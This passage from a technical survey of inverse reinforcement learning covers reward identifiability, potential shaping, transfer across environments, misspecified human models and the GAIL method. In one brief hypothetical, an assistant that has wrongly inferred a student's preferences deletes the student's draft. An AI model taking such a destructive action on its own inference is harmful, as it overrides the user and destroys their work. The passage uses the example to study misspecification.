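In general, the shaped reward for a state and action is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where the average E runs over next states under the old dynamics. Planning in a new environment moves the agent by the new dynamics but leaves the old average in the table, so the terms no longer cancel. Each action keeps a surplus equal to γ times the difference between the old and new averages of Φ. If the surplus differs between actions, it can change which one looks best. A table with a separate entry for each next state would have avoided this, because it would pay 9 points for arriving at the office by either turn. But recordings from one environment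 don't show whether the 9 points belong to the turn or to the arrival. This is how Rawat and Rust's self-driving car could fail on country roads.

### What one environment can reveal

GenPQR relies on the relation log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which holds for a noisily rational demonstrator with β = 1. Splitting Q(s, a) into the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

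(For other values of β, the logarithm is divided by β.) Demonstrations determine the first term on the right but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that the engineer can choose any numbers for V. Each choice gives exactly one reward function, under which the observed policy is the noisily rational policy and the chosen V is its value.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy gives only 300 independent probabilities, three per state, because the fourth follows from the other three. That leaves 100 free numbers, one V(s) for each state. Setting them all to zero gives log π(a | s), which is the cloned policy written as a reward. Any two rewards that fit the policy differ by a potential shaping, with Φ equal to the difference between their choices of V. Even unlimited demonstrations from one environment therefore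 identify the reward only up to potential shaping.

To guarantee exact transfer to arbitrary dynamics, the engineer must know the reward up to a constant, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 and cite in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Adding a constant c to the reward does not change which policy is best, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy in every environment. But if the reward is off by a shaping potential that varies between states, some arbitrarily small change to the dynamics will make one action lead to higher-potential states more often than before, and that action will be overvalued. So without some restriction on the reward, a single environment cannot guarantee exact transfer, even to environments with very similar dynamics.

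### Restricting what the reward can depend on

One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This assumption excludes the shaped reward at the junction, which is 9 for one action and 0 for another in the same state. More generally, it allows a shaping change only if the average of Φ over next states is the same for every action. When actions lead to sufficiently different states, only a constant Φ meets this condition. AIRL, a neural-network method covered in a later section, relies on the state-only assumption.

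However, a state-only reward cannot represent preferences about the actions themselves. A driver may dislike left turns wherever they lead, and a robot's movements use energy whatever state they lead to. If the demonstrator has such preferences, a state-only reward will either fit the behaviour badly or misrepresent them as preferences about states.

An engineer can instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Abbeel and Ng did. With three features, the engineer has only three weights to find, and most potentials change the reward in ways that no weighted sum of those features can match. The reward can still reflect preferences about actions if the engineer includes them as features.

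### The same person in two environments

The other way is to watch someone with the same reward under different dynamics. Each environment gives its own expression for the reward, and the two must agree for every state and action:

log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γE₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γE₂[V₂(s′)]

The subscripts mark the two environments. The engineer knows both policies and both sets of dynamics, so the only unknowns are the values V₁ and V₂. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 linear equations in 200 unknowns. The equations can never determine V₁ and V₂ completely, because adding the same constant to both still satisfies them. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two environments differ enough for this to be the only remaining ambiguity, the reward is known up to a constant.

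Their condition was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, they place the tables I − γP₁ₐ and I − γP₂ₐ side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states under that action in each environment. They then stack the results for all the actions into one matrix. The two demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of its linearly independent rows, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

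The environments need not look very different to pass. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-cell grid also passed. A random step to a neighbouring cell replaced the agent's chosen move 20% of the time in one version and 40% of the time in the other. Two demonstrators in the same environment can be enough if one discounts the future more heavily than the other. The test for that case is the same as the test for a state-only reward with one demonstrator.

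In some environments, however, no number of demonstrators is enough. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with a variable, such as the weather or a stock index, that develops independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. If the driver enjoys sunshine, for example, the sunshine adds the same amount to her total reward whichever road she takes, so her choices can't reveal that she enjoys it.

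An agent that plans her routes doesn't need to know, though, as long as it cannot change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore gave a weaker condition for transfer to one particular new environment. They proved that every reward that fits the existing demonstrations produces the best policy there if and only if watching a demonstrator there would not narrow the feasible set further.

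The junction example shows how the two conditions differ. Recordings from before and after the rebuilding rule out the misleading reward, because the driver turns left afterwards. But they don't fully identify her reward, which would require a rank of 7. With four states, counting the end of the trip as one, the rank is only 5. Every trip passes through the junction, then one of two destinations, then ends, so we can't tell from her choices at which stage she receives a reward that she gets on every trip. This ambiguity does no harm in any town where the junction leads to the same two places.

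Rolland and colleagues tested the weaker condition on a grid where wind pushed the agent in a random direction at each step, so the full reward could not be recovered. But four demonstrators, each facing a different mix of winds, were enough to train an optimal agent for any other mix, and adding more demonstrators brought no improvement.

Their other test used a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates by itself. The model had 400 states. Observing the firm at two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification. The reward still transferred to an environment fifteen times as volatile as the more volatile of the two. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the observations identified all three weights exactly.

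### A reversed reward that fits both demonstrators

All of these results assume that the engineer knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the engineer can only find a reward under which the demonstrators' policies are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where such a reward is the exact opposite of the true one.

The example has two states, pictured as a cold room and a warm room, and two actions. The person earns 1 point for each step in the warm room and nothing in the cold one, chooses noisily with β = 1, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

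In the first environment, the person has a 0.75 probability of being in the cold room at the next step whatever they do, so they choose actions at random. They would also choose at random if they hated the warm room, so the reversed reward (−1 for the warm room and 0 for the cold one) fits their behaviour perfectly.

In the second environment, the probability that the person is in the cold room at the next step is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in the cold room raises it to, say, 0.35. This gives the person a slight reason to avoid action 0 there, so they take the alternative about 52.4% of the time. Under the reversed reward, they would take it 47.6% of the time. Scored by the reversed reward, the person's behaviour falls only about 0.013 points short of the best possible. An engineer would need more than a thousand recorded choices in the cold room to tell the two rewards apart with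 95% confidence.

The pair of environments still passes the rank test, and would pass even if the exception were a thousandth of a percentage point. The engineer could rule out the reversed reward with perfect knowledge of the policies, but with a realistic amount of data, that reward appears to fit very well.

In a third environment, the person's actions have a large effect. Nobody ever leaves the warm room, and from the cold room action 0 stays put while action 1 leads to the warm room. An agent with the reversed reward stays in the cold room about 96% of the time at each step. It loses about 4.81 points on average over the two possible starting rooms, out of about 16.2. (The formula printed for this environment describes a different one, where the loss would be about 1.14. The published figure of 4.81 belongs to the version described here.)

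These scores include the bonus for varied choices that the noisy-rationality model adds to the reward. An agent that starts in the warm room loses nothing. If we count only points for warmth, an agent that starts in the cold room collects about 8.8 with the true reward and 2.7 with the reversed one.

### Measuring how different two environments are

The rank test is pass or fail, and the example barely passes. Cao and colleagues had already warned that when the policies and dynamics are estimated, the equations also need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data don't cause large errors in the solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the test with a graded measure.

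In each environment, the rewards that fit the demonstrator are the true reward plus any shaping change possible under that environment's dynamics. For two environments, these sets are like two straight lines that cross at the true reward. The rank test checks only that the lines are distinct. With finite data, each line widens into a band, and the engineer can't tell apart the rewards where the bands overlap. This overlap is a small square if the bands cross at a right angle, but if they are almost parallel, it is a long sliver whose tips lie far from the true reward, and the reversed reward lies in such a sliver.

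With more than two states, the sets have many dimensions, and principal angles replace the single angle between two lines. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one set and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on. The first angle is always zero because both sets contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is greater than zero exactly when the rank test is passed, and its size measures the margin.

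Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that if each of two demonstrators loses at most ε under the inferred reward, then an agent using that reward in any environment loses at most

ε / (C × sin²(θ₂/2))

where C depends on the problem but not on θ₂. Reducing θ₂ from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times as large.

The formula is more useful for choosing environments than for deciding how much data to collect, because C can be tiny. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound contains factors that multiply ε by more than a trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and reflect the worst case.

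In their simulations, the angle θ₂ predicted transfer. Two demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind of the same strength. Stronger winds made θ₂ larger, and the inferred rewards worked better both in a south wind and in a calm grid with rearranged controls. Each demonstrator supplied between a thousand and a million demonstrations, far more than a person could give.

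A second theorem covers a single demonstrator. It bounds the loss in a new environment by the larger of two terms. One term accounts for the error on the original demonstrations, and the other grows with the squared sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. A reward learned in one environment can therefore be good enough in very similar ones, although it may not transfer exactly.

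### Averaging over everything that fits

An engineer with recordings from one environment, and no grounds for restricting the reward, must still choose a policy for the next environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they make this choice. Many use an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, which works if that reward happens to be close to the true one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. Bayesian methods minimise the average loss, which requires a prior.

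Lazzati and Metelli showed that a natural prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more probable than others before any behaviour is observed. They constructed priors that give every policy the same weight in the demonstrator's environment. For a noisy demonstrator, these priors include only policies that give each action at least a minimum probability. They then derived a formula for the reward centroid, which is the average of the feasible rewards. For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, the centroid assigns 1 to the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there. For a noisily rational demonstrator, it is log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s.

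Both formulas reward the agent for doing what the demonstrator did. To see the effect, Lazzati and Metelli took a demonstrator who moved a few cells to the right on a grid and stopped, then reversed the controls so that the action for "right" moved the agent left. The agent that planned with the centroid largely repeated the recorded actions and behaved much like a policy designed to mimic the demonstrator as closely as the new environment allowed.

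This result suggests that inferring a reward is not enough to generalise better than copying. An engineer who averages evenly over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations from one environment ends up close to behavioural cloning. Doing better takes information that those demonstrations don't contain, such as a restriction on the reward, an informative prior, or behaviour from other environments.

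### Choosing environments to teach in

If demonstrations from several environments are needed, the choice of environments matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher who knows the true reward and wants to convey it with as little effort as possible. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the teacher can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory, or stop the agent partway.

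Larian and colleagues proved that one environment can leave the reward weights ambiguous even with unlimited feedback of every kind. For example, if every path through a park crosses the same amount of grass, nothing a walker does on those paths or says about them reveals how much they dislike grass. Feedback from a park with a different layout can resolve the ambiguity.

With only five items of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because each demonstration implies that the chosen path beats many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most. A demonstration compares only trajectories with the same starting point, whereas a teacher can compare trajectories that start in different places. This probably helps because, by the telescoping sum, shaping changes a trajectory's total by −Φ(s₀), which cancels between trajectories with the same start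 but not between those with different starts.

Their algorithm lists all the constraints on the weights that feedback in the available environments could produce. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, and picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way. Larian and colleagues tested it on two families of 50 small grid environments each, keeping 10 from each family for testing. Rewards learned from the feedback it picked led to no loss in the test environments of one family and almost none in the other. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to clear losses in both.

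Random teaching used only slightly more environments (5.2 against 4.3 for demonstrations in the first family), so the gain came from choosing better environments and better feedback within them. But Larian and colleagues did not compare the results with cloning, and their teacher started with the weights that IRL is supposed to find.

### Choosing environments while learning

A learner that doesn't know the reward can still choose which environments to request demonstrations in. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this situation in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

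For each available environment, the learner calculates how strongly a noisily rational person's behaviour there would respond to a change in each combination of reward weights. The stronger the response, the more a demonstration there would reveal about that combination. The learner then asks for a demonstration in the environment where it would learn most about the combinations that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. These calculations depend on the current estimate of the reward, so the learner first warms up by going through the environments in turn.

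Villin and colleagues proved that after n rounds the largest loss in any of the available environments is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. Other environments have an additional loss, which comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this additional loss.

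They compared the method with others on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, either from ten training environments or from only one of them. The table shows each method's largest loss across 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. In the evenly diverse sets, all the training environments differed substantially from one another, while in the uneven sets some were similar and others were outliers.

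| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen actively, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, environments chosen actively after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME, an imitation method trained across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

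With demonstrations from one environment, cloning beat IRL in both columns, even though the IRL agent had more information about each test environment and planned afresh in it, while the clone used the same policy in all of them. The theory of shaping gives reason to expect this result, since the inferred reward partly reflected the dynamics of the demonstrator's environment.

In the evenly diverse sets, most of the improvement came with varied demonstrations. Even though RIME infers no reward, it closed most of the gap between cloning from one environment and the best IRL method. In the uneven sets, variety alone did little. IRL that took the ten environments in turn barely beat a clone trained in one of them, and only actively choosing the environments gave a large advantage. When Villin and colleagues used training environments that all revealed the same information about the reward, all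 methods, including cloning, did about equally well in those environments.

Active choice saved the most demonstrations on a set of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the level that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The warm-up that the proof requires made the method slower here too.

All of these demonstrators were simulated, and they followed the noisily rational rule exactly, with a β that the learner knew. The learner's inferences can depend heavily on this. For example, it often asked for demonstrations in mazes where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered these mazes at random, so the learner correctly inferred that all the ordinary cells were worth the same. A person in such a maze might search along the walls or stand still, and the same calculation would then lead the learner to infer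 preferences the person didn't have.

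## What goes wrong when the model of the human is wrong

To infer what a person wants from what they do, IRL has to assume how their wants lead to their actions. After the walker took path B twice, the probability that they disliked grass rose to 0.982, but this assumes they followed the noisily rational rule with β = 1. If β is 0.25, the same two trips raise the probability to only 0.731, because a walker that erratic often takes the worse path. If the walker didn't know that path A existed, they would have taken B whether or not they disliked grass, so the probability stays at 0.5.

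Misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of human choice and how people really choose, can make an engineer confident in a wrong conclusion. A walker with β = 0.25 who doesn't mind grass takes path B twice in a row about 14% of the time. An engineer who assumes β = 1 expects a walker who doesn't mind grass to do this only 1.4% of the time, and so concludes with 98% confidence that this one dislikes grass.

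The engineer may also lack information that the walker had. For example, path A might have been flooded, but the recording doesn't show it. A good decision then looks like a poor one, and standard IRL may infer a misleading reward. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for settings like healthcare, where a doctor may act on something that never enters the patient's record. The method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, a missing observation may explain the decisions better than an odd preference.

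People's mistakes also follow patterns. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. Under a model with only random errors, that explanation is no more likely than the opposite one, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. An assistant that assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

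### Which errors matter

An error in β can be harmless, because, as Villin and colleagues point out, it only rescales the inferred reward.

But this holds only if the engineer leaves the scale of the reward free. Suppose the walker has w = 2 and β = 0.25, and so takes path B on 62% of trips. An engineer who assumes β = 1 and fixes the penalty on length at 1 will infer that w = 1.25, and observing more trips through the same park will only make the engineer more confident in that estimate. On a new map, the walker can choose between a path of length 5 with 1 unit of grass and a path of length 6.5 with no grass. The engineer's agent recommends the shorter path, although the walker would prefer the longer one.

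A wrong assumption about how much people discount future rewards can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose someone stops at a café worth 4 points to them instead of walking three steps further to a restaurant worth 10. Their discount factor is 0.7, so from where they stand the restaurant is worth only 3.4. An engineer who assumes that they don't discount concludes that they prefer the café, and an agent given the inferred reward will choose the café even when the two are next door.

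Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which errors the standard models tolerate in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to agree with the true one about which policies are best, and their stricter standard requires it to agree about the order of all policies. The noisily rational rule in Bayesian IRL tolerates a fair amount of error by the weaker standard. It treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one, so the exact frequencies don't matter as long as the best actions are the most frequent. The person at the café fails this condition because their usual choice isn't the one that earns them the most reward.

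Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. In the previous section's example of warm and cold rooms, people who like warmth and people who hate it behave almost alike, so a slight habit of choosing one action more often than the other would be enough to reverse the inferred reward.

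Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began with a negative result. When actions are continuous, someone can always invent a human who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The invented human differs from the model only at the precise actions in the recording, like a driver with a special attachment to the exact steering angles that the engineer happened to record. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, and they proved that a condition called strong log-concavity rules them out. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least some amount c, as the reward weights θ change. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must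 never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed choices

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Halving it halves the bound, so a more accurate model of people gives a tighter guarantee about the reward.

The two conclusions are compatible because c measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. In the two rooms, behaviour hardly responds, so c is essentially zero and the bound gives no protection. The guarantee also covers only the error in the weights, and Hong and colleagues note that the dynamics of a new environment can amplify a small error there into a large loss.

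They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so assuming they played well led to the wrong inferred position. As Hong and colleagues moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a policy cloned from the players, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. This is encouraging, but there was only one number to infer, and cloning the players' policy requires games where the pad's position is already known.

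### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An engineer who doesn't know how people choose might try to infer that along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot settle both. They call whatever turns a person's reward into a policy the person's planner. A planner and a reward are compatible with the behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces the observed policy. Several very different pairs are compatible with the driver's trips on the ring road:

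| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best route | Loses points for minutes and stop signs |
| Picks the worst route | Gains points for minutes and stop signs |
| Picks whatever earns most at this moment | 1 point for each turn she in fact takes, 0 for any other |
| Makes the turns she in fact makes, whatever the reward | Always zero |

All four pairs predict the same trips, but a car that plans well with the second reward will look for long routes with many stop signs. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, for any policy an agent follows, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

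Watching someone in a second environment can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't help here. The pairs remain compatible even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two pairs in the table consist of the policy plus a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The second pair is the first with two minus signs added, so it is barely more complex than the first.

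The argument also depends on the sensible pair being clearly more complex than the odd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their reasons are that a sensible pair has to specify every human bias in detail, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, a bias called anchoring, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But this shows only that the sensible pair is complex, and human behaviour is complex too. If people do roughly pursue goals, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain the sensible planner and reward, and the odd pairs would then be slightly longer. Even so, the pair with the reversed reward would be only a few symbols longer. A difference that small depends on the programming language, so it is a weak reason to rule out the opposite of what someone wants.

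### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and still hope that a few of them, plus enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences. For instance, assuming that people are usually trying to do something sensible rules out the planner that picks the worst route.

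Evidence other than behaviour can also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she will. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but if Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could check whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

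The post *normative assumptions need not be complex* extends this idea by describing a short program that searches an agent's code for a part that scores histories and a part that uses those scores to choose actions. If the program can verify that the agent works this way, it returns the scoring part as the reward. That reward may be far more complex than the program that found it, so a short assumption can pick out a complicated set of preferences. But the program would find no such parts in a human brain, so it would return a reward of zero. A version for people would need many assumptions about how people work, and nobody has written one.

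The reply therefore succeeds in principle. IRL has always relied on a normative assumption, usually noisy rationality, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that it needs one. Behaviour can still count against particular assumptions. For example, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but some of them take the $100 when day 30 comes, which no fixed discount factor can explain. The engineer still needs other grounds for choosing among the assumptions that survive such tests.

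### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested how well a neural network could learn the way a person plans, given a few assumptions. They assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the engineer knows the true reward in some tasks or the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the reward estimates together to fit the demonstrations.

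The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents on small grids. Some were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged risks, and half of them also chose their actions with some randomness. The table shows how much of the best possible reward an agent collected when it planned perfectly with the inferred reward.

| How the planner was obtained | Average share of best reward |
|---|---|
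| Network trained to imitate perfect demonstrators | 67.0% |
| Network trained to imitate noisily rational demonstrators | 79.7% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network and rewards adjusted together, after learning perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Network and rewards adjusted together from scratch | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no learned biases | 71.9% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But the exact algorithm beat both successful learning methods for all six demonstrators who chose without noise, including the biased ones, scoring between 87% and 99%. Shah and colleagues concluded that a neural network's planning errors can outweigh what it gains by learning biases. The exact algorithm's average is low because it failed with some noisy demonstrators, scoring below 9% for two. The best method also needed 7,000 tasks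 with known rewards, far more than any person could supply.

The network that started from scratch predicted behaviour well, even though the rewards it inferred were nearly useless. On grids with the same rewards but new walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that had first learned perfect planning. It had evidently split the behaviour into a planner and a reward that worked only with that planner. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, and it weakens an important test of IRL. When a system learns the planner as well as the reward, correct predictions in new conditions support the two together, but they don't show that the reward is right.

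### Biases that reveal more

Biased behaviour can also be more informative than perfect behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a grid with a large reward beyond a dangerous hole and a small reward nearby. A perfectly rational person goes round the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 point or nothing, so an engineer can't tell from the route which it is. A short-sighted person goes to the small reward if it is worth anything, and an engineer who knows the person is short-sighted can tell from that choice that the small reward has value.

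Chan and colleagues found the same effect in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards. They tried eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including random noise, optimism and several forms of short-sightedness. When the engineer modelled the departure correctly and had enough data, all but one kind revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, at one or more strengths. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

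The advantage disappears when the engineer models the person incorrectly. An engineer who assumes the short-sighted person is noisily rational concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. In the simulations, treating biased people as noisily rational could leave the engineer with worse beliefs about their rewards than the engineer had before seeing any behaviour.

A rough model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases an engineer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. This was true even when the engineer confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limit on how many steps ahead the person looks. These results fit Hong and colleagues' finding that better models of people lead to better inferred rewards. But the biased people in Chan and colleagues' study were all simulated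 and had only one bias each, whereas real people have several at once.

### Learning from people who are not experts

A person may also change during the recording because they are still learning the task or what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the learner's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by treating the learner's latest choice as the best one. For a single repeated decision, the observer's total loss is at most 1 point more than the bound on the learner's total loss.

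This amounts to copying, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee much more under that assumption. In particular, no method can guarantee that its estimates of the sizes of the rewards will improve. A viewer who has settled on thrillers may find comedies almost as good or unbearable, and their choices look the same either way. A method can recover the sizes under a stronger assumption, that the person chooses noisily with a known β and their own estimates of the rewards approach the truth.

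Another approach, from Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, needs only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses, not a model of how people make mistakes. Suppose two walkers share the same w. One takes path B and loses at most half a point, so w is at least 0.75. The other takes path A and loses at most one point, so w is at most 1.5. The feasible reward set is therefore every w from 0.75 to 1.5. Additional demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

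Demonstrators who all perform poorly can therefore still reveal a good reward if they are good at different things. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the others. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, and most demonstrators ignored any given portal.

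Kim and colleagues' method also used a policy assumed to be worse than the demonstrators, and it chose the reward that separated the two as widely as possible. This extra information may explain part of its advantage. The method also depends heavily on the limits. If the first walker loses a full point by taking path B, then w is 0.5, which the half-point limit rules out. If the limits are too generous, almost any reward fits. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance. But a limit on how much someone loses is a claim about their true reward, so it is a normative assumption. Although it is weaker than a complete model of human choice, the engineer still cannot get it from behaviour alone.

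### Whether a reward function can represent what people value

All of these methods assume that some reward function represents what the person wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that using a single numerical scale assumes all values can be compared, when some may not be.

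Suppose someone can't decide whether a career in law or music would be better for them. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would decide the choice, but often it doesn't. A reward function has to rank one career above the other or rank them equally, and a noisily rational model would represent the person's hesitation as random error around two similar values.

A reward for keeping promises can reproduce the behaviour of someone who keeps them, but it doesn't include that person's reasons. Those reasons determine what the person would do if the one they made the promise to no longer cared about it.

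The best reply is that a reward function only has to be good enough for a particular job. The driver does trade minutes against stop signs, and a car can plan her route without a theory of her values. For harder cases, an engineer can use a set of reward functions and rank one option above another only when every function in the set agrees. The two careers can then remain unranked both before and after the rise in salary. IRL researchers already compute such sets, but they use them to represent the engineer's uncertainty, which more data should reduce. If the person's own values don't rank the two careers, more data won't produce a ranking. Behaviour may not show whether the engineer lacks data or the person has no ranking, because the person eventually has to choose a career either way.

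An engineer can also let the reward depend on more of the situation, such as who made a promise and whether the other person still wants it kept. The reward then represents the person's values more accurately if the engineer chooses the right features. But a reward that can depend on anything can fit any behaviour, just as the reward that gives the driver a point for each turn she takes fits her route. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the reward captures her values.

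None of this answers another part of the objection, which is that people's preferences don't settle what an AI system should do. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and agreed on by the people affected. Even if IRL perfectly recovered the reward of a driver who enjoys tailgating, her passengers and the drivers in front would have a say in whether her car should tailgate.

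## Neural-network methods and their tests in changed simulations

For the driver, an engineer could list minutes and stop signs in advance as the features of the reward. Nobody has such a list for a four-legged robot, whose state consists of dozens of joint angles and speeds, or for a robot arm that works from camera images. A neural network can compute the reward from the raw state, using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers in place of a few weights. Training then has to determine which properties of the state matter as well as how much.

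Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explained the benefits and drawbacks of this flexibility. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the listed features, a policy can do as well as the demonstrator on every reward the list allows and still behave differently. A network avoids this problem because it can represent almost any reward, but it easily overfits a limited number of recordings. It also loses the protection a short feature list gives against shaped versions of the true reward, because it can represent all of them.

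### GAIL and the vanishing reward

Ho and Ermon also asked why an engineer who only wants to imitate should infer a reward, since classical methods must solve many planning problems to find one. They proved that if IRL may use any reward function, planning with the inferred reward produces a policy that takes the same actions in the same states as often as the demonstrator does. A method can therefore aim for that match directly, without inferring a reward. But an exact match is the wrong aim when recordings are finite, because the learner would have to avoid every state that happens to be missing from them.

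Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a looser criterion. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the learner's policy produces behaviour, and a network called the discriminator estimates D(s, a), the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrations and not from the learner. Training repeats three steps:

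1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D rises on the demonstrations and falls on the learner's recordings.
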